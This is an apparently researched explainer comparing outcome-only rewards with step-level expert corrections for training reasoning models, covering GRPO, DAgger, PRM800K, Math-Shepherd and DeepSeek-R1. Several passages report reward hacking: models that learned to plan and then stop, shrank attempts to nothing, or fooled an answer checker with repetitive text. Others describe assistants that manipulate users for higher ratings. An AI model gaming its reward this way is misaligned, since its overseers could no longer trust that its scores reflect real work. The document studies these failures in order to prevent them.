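# Expert corrections inside a model's reasoning as training data, compared with rewarding only the final answer

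## How a reasoning model learns from answers, steps and corrections

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its work on a problem before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are early examples. The written work is the model's *reasoning trace*, and it can be long. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of training methods for such models, gives about 500 tokens for school-level word problems and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics. (A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes: a short word, or a piece of a longer one.)

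Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding them when their final answer is correct. This needs no expert beyond whoever wrote down the correct answer, and it has worked very well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. But it leaves out what an expert could add about the steps in between, such as that line 40 contains the mistake, or that the approach was sound and only the last calculation was wrong. Training can use that knowledge too, but collecting it takes experts' time.

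A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and every training method adjusts the model so that some tokens become more likely and others less likely. The methods differ in whose text they use and in how much they raise or lower each token's probability.

### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, somebody supplies finished text and training raises the probability that the model gives to it, one token at a time. For a problem $x$ and a text made of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the quantity that training reduces (the loss) is

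$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability of token $t$ given the problem and every earlier token. A token that the model already expected, with probability 0.9, adds about 0.1 to the loss. A token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so surprising tokens pull hardest.

The mask $m_t$ is either 1 or 0. When it is 0, the token drops out of the sum and training no longer trains the model to produce it, but the model still uses the token to predict what follows. The prompt is the part most often masked. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, explains that a loss on the user's question wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts.

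Masking matters more when training text includes corrections, because the text also includes mistakes that the model should not learn to copy. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Han, Di and colleagues (2026) used training examples that contained a wrong first answer, a critique of it and a revision. They masked the wrong answer, so the model learned to write the critique and revision with the mistake in view but was not trained to produce the mistake. Other language models, not people, wrote the critiques and revisions.

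The text can also come from the model itself. In rejection fine-tuning, the developer samples many *rollouts* (complete attempts at a problem), discards those that fail a check, usually of the final answer, and fine-tunes on the rest. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared drawing all the rollouts from the starting model with drawing fresh ones from the model as it changed. The two methods performed similarly early in training, but later the fresh rollouts gave clearly better results. Text that the current model would be likely to write is *on-policy*. A textbook solution, or a rollout from before the model changed, is *off-policy* to some degree.

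### Reinforcement learning from the final answer

Rejection fine-tuning learns nothing from failures, since it discards them. Reinforcement learning uses both kinds of attempt. The model tries the same problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward $r$ of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. The *advantage* of attempt $i$ is its reward minus the average over the group of $G$ attempts:

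$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j.$$

Training then makes every token of attempt $i$ more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of $A_i$.

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Each correct attempt has an advantage of $1 - 0.25 = +0.75$, and each of the six failures has an advantage of $0 - 0.25 = -0.25$. The advantages always sum to zero. In this example, training reinforces each correct attempt more strongly than it discourages each failure.

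The most common algorithm of this family is GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. It needs less memory and computation than the older standard method, which trained a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the estimate instead. It also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. With two successes in eight attempts, the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantages become about +1.73 for the successes and −0.58 for the failures.

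Researchers disagree about that division. A group with one success in eight has a smaller standard deviation, 0.33, so its lone success gets +2.65. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argued that this biases training, because problems count for more or less depending on their difficulty. Dropping the division removes the bias, but it isn't clear that this is better. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, simulated both versions without a language model, using 6,000 artificial problems with a single adjustable number each. The hardest quarter of the problems reached a mean success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it.

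Both versions share a more serious limitation. If all eight attempts fail, the average is 0 and every advantage is $0 - 0 = 0$. Nothing changes in the model. (Eight successes give zero as well, but there the model has little left to learn.) For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, a group yields no update with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

For groups of eight, this is under 1% when the success rate is 50%, about 66% when it is 5%, and about 92% when it is 1%.

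Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With groups of eight attempts, 44% of the problems would give no update. Groups of 64 would reduce this only to 17%, while requiring eight times as many attempts. The share depends on how hard the problems are for the model. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, collected Olympiad-level problems for a 4-billion-parameter model and found that more than 80% of groups contained no correct attempt at the start of training.

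Making more attempts at each problem helps slowly. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* that the chance of a mixed group on a very hard problem is roughly $G \times p$, where $G$ is the number of attempts and $p$ is the chance that each one succeeds. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight is usable less than 1% of the time. Each problem also appears only a few times, fewer than seven per run on average in the training runs that *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tracked. Some methods discard the unusable groups and sample other problems instead, which saves computation but doesn't help the model solve the hardest problems. The case for expert input is clearest on problems that the model never solves, because the final answer alone gives it nothing to learn from.

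### One wrong step in twenty

Even a mixed group leaves out a lot. Suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 4 or by 6, and it writes a trace of 20 steps. By step 11 it has correctly found 250 multiples of 4 and 166 multiples of 6, and has noted that numbers divisible by both are counted twice and need to be subtracted once. In step 12 it wrongly states that the numbers divisible by both are the multiples of 24, of which there are 41. They are actually the multiples of 12, of which there are 83. The model does the remaining arithmetic correctly in steps 13 to 20, but its answer is 375 instead of 333.

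If two of the other seven attempts succeed, every token in this one gets an advantage of −0.25, so training discourages the eleven sound steps as much as step 12. If another attempt had reached 333 through two errors that cancelled out, training would have reinforced both.

*Credit assignment* is the task of working out which steps caused the success or failure. A step's credit can be defined exactly as the expected reward just after the step minus the expected reward just before it. Suppose the model reaches 333 in three tries out of ten when it continues from the end of step 11, but never when it continues from the end of step 12. Step 12 then has a credit of −0.3, and steps 13 to 20 have a credit of zero because the expected reward was already zero. These values depend on which model writes the continuations (one that habitually rechecks its claims would show a smaller drop at step 12),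 and Zhang warns against treating credit as a single number apart from such choices. Estimating credit this way also takes a lot of computation. Ten continuations from each of 20 steps means 200 partial rollouts to analyse one failure, whereas a competent reader can find step 12 in a minute.

Outcome-only reward still works because sound steps also appear in successful attempts, so much of the misplaced blame cancels out over many groups. Zhang calls the uniform advantage "a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter trajectories". The problem gets worse as attempts get longer. Yang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro locate the first error in failed traces, and more than 60% of those errors came after the 50th step. If those locations are about right, a typical failed trace contains dozens of good steps that outcome-only reward makes less likely along with the bad one.

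Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that the same problem can become different training data depending on where the feedback enters. For the trace above, an expert could supply any of the following.

| Expert input | For this trace | Information beyond "375 is wrong" | Usual role in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 333 | None | One advantage for the whole attempt |
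| Verdict on each step | Steps 1 to 11 right, step 12 wrong | Where the error is | Step-level reward, often through a model that learns to predict the verdicts |
| Grade for the whole argument | Half marks, say | How much of the argument holds up | Reward for the whole attempt, also where no short answer exists to check |
| Hint at step 12 | "Is 12 a multiple of 24?" | Where the error is, and which way to go | New text inside the trace, from which the model continues |
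| Full reference solution | A worked count ending in 333 | A complete correct route, with no link to this trace | Text to imitate, or material for a judge or hint-writer |

Marking each step can help with poor credit assignment, but it raises two difficulties. Someone has to decide how to mark steps 13 to 20, which are valid arithmetic on a false number, and the algorithm then has to turn the marks into advantages. *DeepSeekMath* describes a process-supervised version of GRPO in which a trained model scores each step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the scaled scores from its own step to the end. Suppose the scaled scores are +1 for each right step and −1 for each wrong one, and steps 12 to 20 are all marked wrong. Step 12 gets −9, the lowest value in the trace, as intended. But step 11, which is correct, gets −8, because its sum includes the scores of all the wrong steps after it.

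Verdicts also don't provide a correct step to replace a wrong one. Penalising the claim about multiples of 24 makes it less likely, but the probability moves to other continuations, which may be just as wrong. Yang and colleagues raise this objection to step-level scoring in general, arguing that finding a good replacement step is a hard search problem even when the scores are accurate. A hint supplies all or most of a replacement step.

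How much a hint should reveal is a separate problem. Xia and colleagues contrast "try factoring the left-hand side" with a hint that writes out the factors of $x^2 - 5x + 6$. The first suggests a strategy the model might have found by itself, while the second does the critical step for it. A model that succeeds with the second hint may be no better at solving the problem once the hint is removed.

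The reference solution contains the most information but is the hardest to use. It is correct throughout, so it never mentions multiples of 24. A person or a model has to compare it with the trace to find where they diverge. Fine-tuning directly on the reference solution skips this comparison, but it trains the model only on how the argument goes without mistakes.

### Correcting the states a learner actually reaches

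Robotics researchers met this last difficulty long before reasoning models existed. In imitation learning, a program learns a task by copying an expert, for example by predicting how a human driver steers in each situation. The simplest version trains only on situations the expert encountered. An expert driver rarely drifts towards the edge of the road, so the recordings contain almost nothing about how to recover. The learner makes a small error, lands in a situation its training never covered, and is then more likely to err again.

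In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show that if a learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations an expert encounters, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps of acting alone. The bound is quadratic because there are $T$ chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake can lead to errors in up to $T$ later steps. For 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, the worst case is 4 mistakes, compared with 0.2 if errors were independent.

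Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), changes where the expert's advice applies:

1. Train a first learner on the expert's own demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to the second step.

With this procedure, the bound on mistakes grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$, provided the expert can recover from the learner's errors without much further loss. If a single error is unrecoverable, the bound is no better than before. Reasoning seems to be a favourable case, since an expert who spots the false claim at step 12 can point it out and continue from there.

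In a kart-racing game with a human expert, training on more laps of ordinary demonstration did not improve the learner, because the laps were nearly identical. With DAgger, the learner stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of training. In Super Mario Bros., the learner trained only on ordinary demonstrations kept getting stuck against obstacles. Its expert always jumped well before reaching them, so no demonstration showed what to do when standing right in front of one.

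In DAgger, a human expert has the awkward task of giving the right steering for a car that somebody else is steering. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) instead lets the expert decide when to take over. The learner drives until the expert sees it heading into danger, the expert brings the car back to safety, and only that recovery goes into the training data. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the resulting driver had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger driver had one collision and left the road once, while the driver trained by plain imitation had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues caution that the road tests were too few for statistical weight. A hint written into a reasoning trace at its first error follows the same plan, with the practical advantage that the expert can read at leisure instead of having to step in quickly.

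The translation to language models is fairly exact. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), the expert becomes a teacher model, the learner a student model, and the situations the unfinished texts that the student has written. *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 18 kinds of synthetic puzzle. The student wrote the first 4,096 tokens of a trace, a stronger model wrote up to 1,024 more, and the student trained only on the continuation, with its own text masked. This raised the average success rate of a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 3.3% to 7.8%. Training on the teacher's full traces raised it to 5.6% and used up to seven times as much teacher text per problem. A 4-billion-parameter student averaged 23.5% with continuations and 19.9% with full traces, although it solved a slightly higher share of puzzles at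 least once in eight attempts with full traces.

The teacher in that experiment took over at a fixed point, whether or not the student had gone wrong, so the result supports training on situations the student itself reaches but provides little evidence about corrections aimed at an error. The experiment also didn't compare the method with outcome-only reward on the puzzles. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for models that repair software. Teacher and student took turns at random, with the teacher's share shrinking as training went on, and at every turn the student learned from what the teacher would have done. The 4-billion-parameter student resolved 27.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, 3.9 percentage points more than the best rival method. GRPO did worse than that rival, but it trained on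 only 293 tasks, against 2,338 for the DAgger-style student. Those 293 were moderately difficult tasks, on which groups of attempts give mixed results, so the zero-advantage problem affected the comparison through the choice of training tasks.

### Who the expert is

An expert correction can come from three different sources. The first is a person, such as the driver in HG-DAgger or a mathematician who reads the trace above and types a remark after step 11. Each correction then takes a person's time, and new traces need new corrections.

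The second is a person who once wrote a reference solution, which a language model later consults. In Xia and colleagues' method, a model receives the problem, a failed attempt and the reference solution, and writes the hint. The person finishes their work before training begins, and one solution can be used for any number of failed attempts. The model that consults the solution needn't be stronger than the one in training. Yang and colleagues use the same model in both roles, arguing that comparing a trace with a known solution is easier than solving the problem. Ross and colleagues' Mario expert had a similar advantage because it was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, while the learner saw only the screen.

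The third source is a stronger model working without a human solution, as in the experiments of Wang and colleagues on puzzles. This is easy to repeat, but it needs a model that can already do better on the task, and no such model exists for problems that the best current models can't solve. In practice, the second source overlaps with the third. For problems that came without a reference solution, Yang and colleagues had Gemini write one, so no person wrote the solution or the correction.

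## Human verdicts on each step: two early experiments

Two experiments from 2022 and 2023 set the pattern for process supervision. In both, people read a model's attempts at mathematics problems and marked the first mistake. The models are long out of date, and later researchers replaced most of the human marking with automatic labels. The experiments' results are still relevant because those labels are substitutes for human verdicts.

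### Grade-school word problems

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using GSM8K, a collection of school word problems whose answers are all whole numbers. They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model in several ways and measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of test problems that the model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems where the reasoning contains at least one wrong step. A program can measure final-answer error, but people have to read the reasoning to measure trace error, so annotators checked 200 correctly answered problems for each trained model.

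In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. A model trained only on final answers correctly found that he uses 12 masks in two days, but its reasoning included the statement that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", an error that checking the answer would never catch.

Uesato and colleagues used a test to choose the people who judged the steps. They gave 91 candidates solutions whose first mistake three of the researchers had agreed on, and took the 21 who found enough of the mistakes. Each annotator then saw a problem, its reference solution and a model's attempt, and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that stated something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Every step before the mark counted as right, and the marked step and all later ones counted as wrong. In the example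 of multiples of 4 and 6, the valid arithmetic in steps 13 to 20 would all count as wrong.

To make the most of a small budget, the researchers chose problems the model usually failed. They also threw out the work of four annotators who disagreed too often with the others. This left 1,560 attempts at 530 problems, with 9,856 labelled steps.

The researchers originally wanted annotators to rewrite the wrong step as well, but struggled to explain precisely what a good rewrite looked like. Some annotators put the result of a calculation before the calculation, which is difficult for a model that writes from left to right. Others changed the argument to follow the reference solution when the model had been taking a different, valid route. It was also hard to check whether two annotators agreed. The verdicts had none of these problems, so the researchers kept only the verdicts.

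The verdicts were training data for a *process reward model*, a language model that reads an attempt and predicts after each step whether everything so far is correct. It was compared with an outcome reward model, which makes the same kind of prediction but is trained on labels that need no annotators. These labels mark every step as right if the attempt ended in the correct answer, and wrong otherwise.

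Uesato and colleagues used the reward models to choose among 96 finished attempts at a test problem, and for reinforcement learning through repeated rounds of rejection fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning, they kept attempts with a correct final answer or a high score from the outcome reward model. With the process reward model, they instead selected from 96 candidates at each step.

The models also had two starting points. Some began with supervised fine-tuning on the human-written solutions in GSM8K, while the others had only five worked examples in the prompt.

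| Starting point | Reinforcement learning | Choice among 96 attempts | Trace error | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Correct final answers | Majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Human solutions | None | Majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Five examples | Correct final answers | Outcome reward model | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Human solutions | Correct final answers | Outcome reward model | 3.7% | 14.2% |
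| Five examples | Outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | Process reward model | 3.8% | 12.9% |

The best earlier results were a trace error of 14.0% and a final-answer error of 16.8%, from two different models. The new best run reduced these to 3.4% and 12.7%. Its human input was the written solutions and the correct answers, and it used none of the annotators' verdicts on steps. The best run trained on those verdicts had similar error rates, at 3.8% and 12.9%.

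Outcome feedback was the more efficient way to reduce final-answer error. The first two rows differ by only 1.2 percentage points on that measure, although the human solutions contain hundreds of tokens per problem and the answers contain one to four.

Reasoning quality depended more on the method. In models that started from five examples, training directly on final answers gave a trace error of 12.4% at best. Training against the outcome reward model reduced it to 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues concluded that low trace error needs process feedback or a reward model that imitates it. The model in the fourth row is a partial exception. It started from human solutions, then trained on final answers, and reached 3.7% when the outcome reward model helped choose among its attempts.

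The trace error rates are also imprecise. Two people rated each attempt, and the 12.4% is an average. It would be 2.1% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 22.8% if one rater was enough. Under the same two rules, the 5.5% result would be 2.6% or 8.4%. The differences between 3.4%, 3.7% and 3.8% therefore mean very little.

### Why outcome labels were nearly enough

The outcome reward model was trained only on whether final answers were correct, but its predictions matched the annotators' labels for individual steps 85% of the time. They matched the labels for final-answer correctness only 77% of the time.

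The example of multiples helps to explain this. That attempt ended in 375, so outcome labelling marks its eleven sound opening steps "wrong". Other attempts open similarly but reach 333, so their opening steps are marked "right". The reward model can't distinguish these openings, so it learns to give them a middling score. But attempts that contain the false claim about multiples of 24 nearly always fail, so recognising such claims is a good way to predict failure. Uesato and colleagues suspect this is easier to learn than working out the correct answer internally and comparing it with the attempt's answer.

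This depends on wrong steps usually leading to wrong answers. That is mostly true in school mathematics, but Uesato and colleagues warn against assuming it elsewhere. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get better satisfaction ratings, and a reward model trained on those ratings would learn to give manipulation high scores.

Uesato and colleagues also preferred process feedback for safety reasons that their experiment could not test. People can only approve steps that they understand, so training on their approval favours reasoning that people can follow, while training on outcomes favours whatever gets good results. Process feedback also weakens the incentive to tamper with the feedback itself. For example, an assistant trained on its users' long-term satisfaction could earn more reward by steering them towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate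 each action on its own merits, a later change in their tastes does not increase the reward for the action that caused it, so training would not push the assistant to take that action, though it might still do so.

However, judging the steps of a chip design requires people who know how to design chips, while rewarding the outcome only requires measuring things like the chip's area and power consumption. A model's written reasoning also may not match the computation inside the network, so approving the text does not guarantee that the underlying reasoning is sound.

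### PRM800K and choosing among many answers

On GSM8K, the human verdicts were hardly better than outcome labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study, tested them again with a stronger base model (GPT-4), far more human labels and harder problems from the MATH dataset.

Their labellers read the model's attempts and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. They used neutral for ambiguous cases, such as a step that is technically valid but a poor idea. The reward model learned only from labels up to and including the first wrong step. In the example of multiples, it would learn from eleven positive labels and one negative label, and steps 13 to 20 would be left out. This avoids having to decide whether correct arithmetic on a wrong number counts as a correct step.

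The rule also made the comparison with outcome feedback fairer. Both kinds of feedback give the same information about a correct attempt, and for a failed one, process feedback adds only the location of the first mistake. Process feedback need not take much more work, because someone without an answer key must find a mistake anyway to know that a solution is wrong.

The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 attempts at 12,000 problems. OpenAI released it, and researchers later trained many process reward models on it or compared them against it.

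Most failed attempts contain an obvious blunder, and labelling it teaches a reward model little. Lightman and colleagues therefore gave labellers mainly "convincing" wrong answers, which the current process reward model had rated highly despite their wrong final answer. The reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each. The researchers estimated that a label on one of these attempts was worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen attempts. This estimate comes from a smaller simulation in which the large process reward model replaced the human labellers, because using people would have cost too much.

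To compare whole attempts, Lightman and colleagues scored each one by multiplying the reward model's probabilities that the individual steps are correct. A single doubtful step can therefore greatly lower an attempt's score. An attempt with 20 steps at 0.99 each scores about 0.82, but if one of those steps drops to 0.2, the score falls to about 0.17.

In the main test, GPT-4 made 1,860 attempts at each of 500 problems, and each method picked one attempt per problem. The process reward model picked a correct one for 78.2% of problems, the outcome reward model for 72.4%, and majority voting for 69.6%. The gap grew with the number of attempts. On 234 recent exam and competition questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 attempts each, the figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%, in the same order.

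The two reward models had learned from different attempts, though. The outcome reward model had about ten times as many, chosen at random, while the process reward model's labelled set was full of convincing wrong solutions. For a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues needed both kinds of label on the same attempts, so they again used the large process reward model as the labeller and trained much smaller models. The models trained on process labels did better at every dataset size. This is good evidence that it helps to know where the first mistake is, but the labels in this comparison came from a model that imitated people, not directly from people.

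Neither result is about training the model that solves the problems. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning. GPT-4 wrote all its attempts before any reward model scored them, and it was never trained on the scores. A reward model that scores finished attempts well may still be a poor source of reward, because a model in training keeps changing its attempts in whatever way raises the score.

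### Labels from sampled continuations

Most research groups can't label 75,000 attempts by hand. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes how researchers next derived step labels automatically from sampled continuations, and later built reward models that generate written reasoning before judging a step.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, introduced a widely copied version of the sampling method. They define a good step as one from which a model can still reach the correct answer. A second model, the completer, continues the attempt $N$ times from the end of the step, and a program checks the answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$ against the known answer $a^*$. The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed, and the hard label records whether any of them did:

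$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*], \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Humans supply only the correct answer. Wang, Li and colleagues used eight continuations per step and labelled about 440,000 attempts. For the multiples example, the result might look like this.

| Continuing from the end of | A person's verdict | Continuations that reach 333 | Soft label | Hard label |
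|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 11 | Right | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Step 12 | Wrong | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 13 | Valid arithmetic on a false number | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The hard labels locate the mistake at step 12 without a human reader. But if even one of the eight continuations from step 12 corrects the error, perhaps after listing a few numbers divisible by both 4 and 6, including 12, the hard label for that step becomes 1 and the false claim is marked correct. If each continuation has a 10% chance of recovering, the probability that at least one does is $1-0.9^8$, or about 57%. With four continuations, it would be 34%.

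The opposite error occurs on hard problems. If a step is correct but the completer succeeds from there only 5% of the time, there is about a 66% chance ($0.95^8$) that all eight continuations fail and the step is marked incorrect. So the labels are least reliable on the hardest problems, where expert input can help most.

Wang, Li and colleagues checked their method against 160 steps from GSM8K they had labelled by hand. With four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. Using more continuations made the labels less accurate, probably because a wrong step then had more chances to be followed by a lucky recovery to the right answer.

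Unlike Lightman and colleagues, they then used reinforcement learning, with a reward after every step. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With an outcome reward model in place of the process reward model, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%. A Llama model of the same size also gained more from the process reward model than from the outcome reward model on both datasets. The comparison is limited because the outcome reward was a trained model's estimate of whether the answer was correct. The standard reward now comes from a program that checks the answer, which is much harder to exploit.

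### Sampled, model-judged and human labels

Wang, Li and colleagues also found that a reward model trained on their sampled labels was better at choosing among attempts at MATH problems than one trained on PRM800K. They suggested this was because their dataset was four times larger and because the human labels were for text written by GPT-4, which differs from what their own models write. The result seemed to show that researchers could do without human verdicts.

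Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team came to a different view in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, after disappointing results with their own reward models. They trained reward models from the same 7-billion-parameter model on three kinds of label. The first was computed from eight sampled continuations per step. For the second, a 72-billion-parameter language model read the attempts and judged each step. The third was the human labels in PRM800K.

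They tested each reward model on two tasks. One was to choose among eight attempts at a problem. The other was ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in an attempt or state that there is none. The ProcessBench score (F1) is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed attempts and accuracy on sound ones.

| Source of step labels | Labelled attempts | Correct choice among eight | Finding the first wrong step |
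|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The labels rank in opposite orders on the two tasks. Their results barely differed when choosing among eight attempts, and simple majority voting beat all three with 66.2%. The human labels were clearly best for finding mistakes, even though there were fewer than a third as many. PRM800K's labellers had worked only on problems from MATH, yet their advantage over the sampled labels was largest on the two hardest test sets, which contain olympiad-level problems.

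Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to attempts that reach the right answer through a wrong step. They read a sample of correct answers by hand and found such steps in many of them, more often on harder problems. The test of choosing among attempts counts these as successes, so a reward model that overlooks flawed reasoning is not penalized, and one that detects it may score worse. On ProcessBench attempts of this kind, the reward model trained on PRM800K found the wrong step 38.2% of the time on average, compared with 3.8% for one trained on Math-Shepherd's public dataset.

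A person judges whether a step is correct, whereas sampling estimates how likely a particular model is to reach the right answer from that step. The estimate is useful for credit assignment, but it isn't a judgment of correctness. Several public process reward models gave their lowest score to the final step, which contains the answer, in more than 40% of attempts, so they had largely gone back to scoring outcomes.

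Better automatic labels soon did better than human labels, however. Zhang and colleagues kept an attempt only when the sampled labels and the language-model judge agreed on where the first mistake was. About 40% of the attempts survived. The 7-billion-parameter reward model they released, trained on labels filtered this way, scored 73.5 on finding mistakes, compared with 56.5 for the model trained on human labels. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model with no special training for the task, scored 87.9 when asked to judge the steps.

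The advantage of process labels for choosing among answers also shrank. Qwen's largest process reward model picked a correct answer 69.3% of the time when given eight attempts per problem, compared with 68.9% for its outcome reward model of the same size. On another set of benchmarks with 64 attempts per problem, the outcome reward model led 60.5% to 59.2%. The nearly six-point lead that Lightman and colleagues measured for process labels doesn't seem to hold generally.

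Human step labels may matter more where there is less training data and no simple answer to check. *BioPRM* (2026) trains a reward model to judge individual steps in biology lab protocols, and cites similar work on medical and other scientific tasks. It notes that benchmarks such as ProcessBench have shown the limits of trained step judges, which makes general models prompted as critics an important comparison.

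### Rewarding the steps

Zhang and colleagues left open how best to use process reward models in reinforcement learning, which has proved to be the difficult part. A process reward model is a trained network with blind spots. A model trained to raise its scores can engage in *reward hacking*, learning to produce text that scores well without reasoning any better. DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts when it built R1.

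Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, traced much of the trouble to how the scores are added up. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with its own reward plus all the rewards after it. For an attempt with $n$ steps and step rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$, and with no discount for later rewards, step $t$ gets

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_n.$$

The earlier calculation from *DeepSeekMath* showed how this sum penalizes a correct step because wrong steps follow it. A long solution can also receive a higher reward than a short one that is just as good. Twenty steps that each score 0.9 add up to 18, while five such steps add up to 4.5.

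Cheng and colleagues give an example from training in which the model attempted a problem about rotating a complex number. It planned in the first three steps, then carried out the plan in the other six and made mistakes. The reward model, trained on the human labels in PRM800K, sensibly gave the planning steps high scores and the wrong steps negative ones. But the sums were +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82 for the planning steps and negative for all six solving steps, including two that the reward model had scored as right. An update based on these sums makes planning more likely and solving less likely. Over many updates, the model learned to plan and then stop.

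The model could get a high total by writing only steps that were safe from criticism. The verdicts themselves were correct, so more careful labellers would not have helped.

Their remedy starts from how people use process reward models to choose among finished attempts, where the worst step often decides an attempt's score. If $w$ is the worst step, then each step up to $w$ gets the worst step's reward, and each later step gets nothing:

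$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

Extra good steps no longer raise the total, so the method doesn't reward padding or endless planning. If step 12 has the lowest score in the multiples example, steps 13 to 20 are no longer penalized, but the eleven sound steps before it get the same negative value as step 12. This loses some of the precision that step verdicts were supposed to provide. In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a softened version that gives low scores more weight without ignoring the others entirely. In the rotation example, this version made all nine steps less likely and pushed hardest against the first wrong one.

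Training collapsed almost immediately with the usual sum. With the minimum, process rewards alone matched training on checked final answers in about 30% as many training steps. The best model trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 53.3% over five mathematics benchmarks. Its training combined the process rewards with checked final answers on a tenth of the problems.

The new rule did not stop every form of hacking. Cheng and colleagues also describe attempts that shrank to a single step or to none. In other runs, the answer-checking program accepted long, repetitive attempts as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Checked answers can therefore be exploited too, though less easily than a trained judge.

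*VeriGate* (2026) raises the same worry, warning that models trained directly on process reward models can exploit systematic flaws in them, and advises against relying on such scores as the main reward. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also objects that reinforcement learning no longer needed opaque trained judges once programs could check final answers, and that process reward models bring those judges back at the level of steps. It proposes fixed checks on each operation that a program performs, which need no labelled steps, and points to recent work that trains step judges with formal verification tools instead of human labels. Both approaches require steps that software can check, and much ordinary written reasoning isn't in that form.

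## DeepSeek: from answer-only reward to proofs graded by experts

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published two reasoning systems in 2025 that were trained with very different rewards. It trained DeepSeek-R1 mainly by checking final answers with simple programs, which was enough for R1 to match OpenAI's o1 in mathematics. But R1's training questions left out proofs, because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct. For DeepSeekMath-V2, ten months later, DeepSeek had mathematical experts grade proofs and trained a model to grade as they did.

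### Rewarding R1 by rule

In *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025, published in *Nature* that September), Daya Guo, Dejian Yang and colleagues started with an experimental version called R1-Zero. They applied GRPO directly to a 671-billion-parameter base model, with no supervised fine-tuning first. They suspected that human solutions would hold the model back, partly because people often leave their checking and second thoughts out of written solutions.

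The reward combined two rules with equal weight. The first gave credit only for a correct result, which a program checked by comparing the mathematical answer with the known one or by running the model's code against a set of tests. The second gave credit for putting the reasoning between the required tags, regardless of its content.

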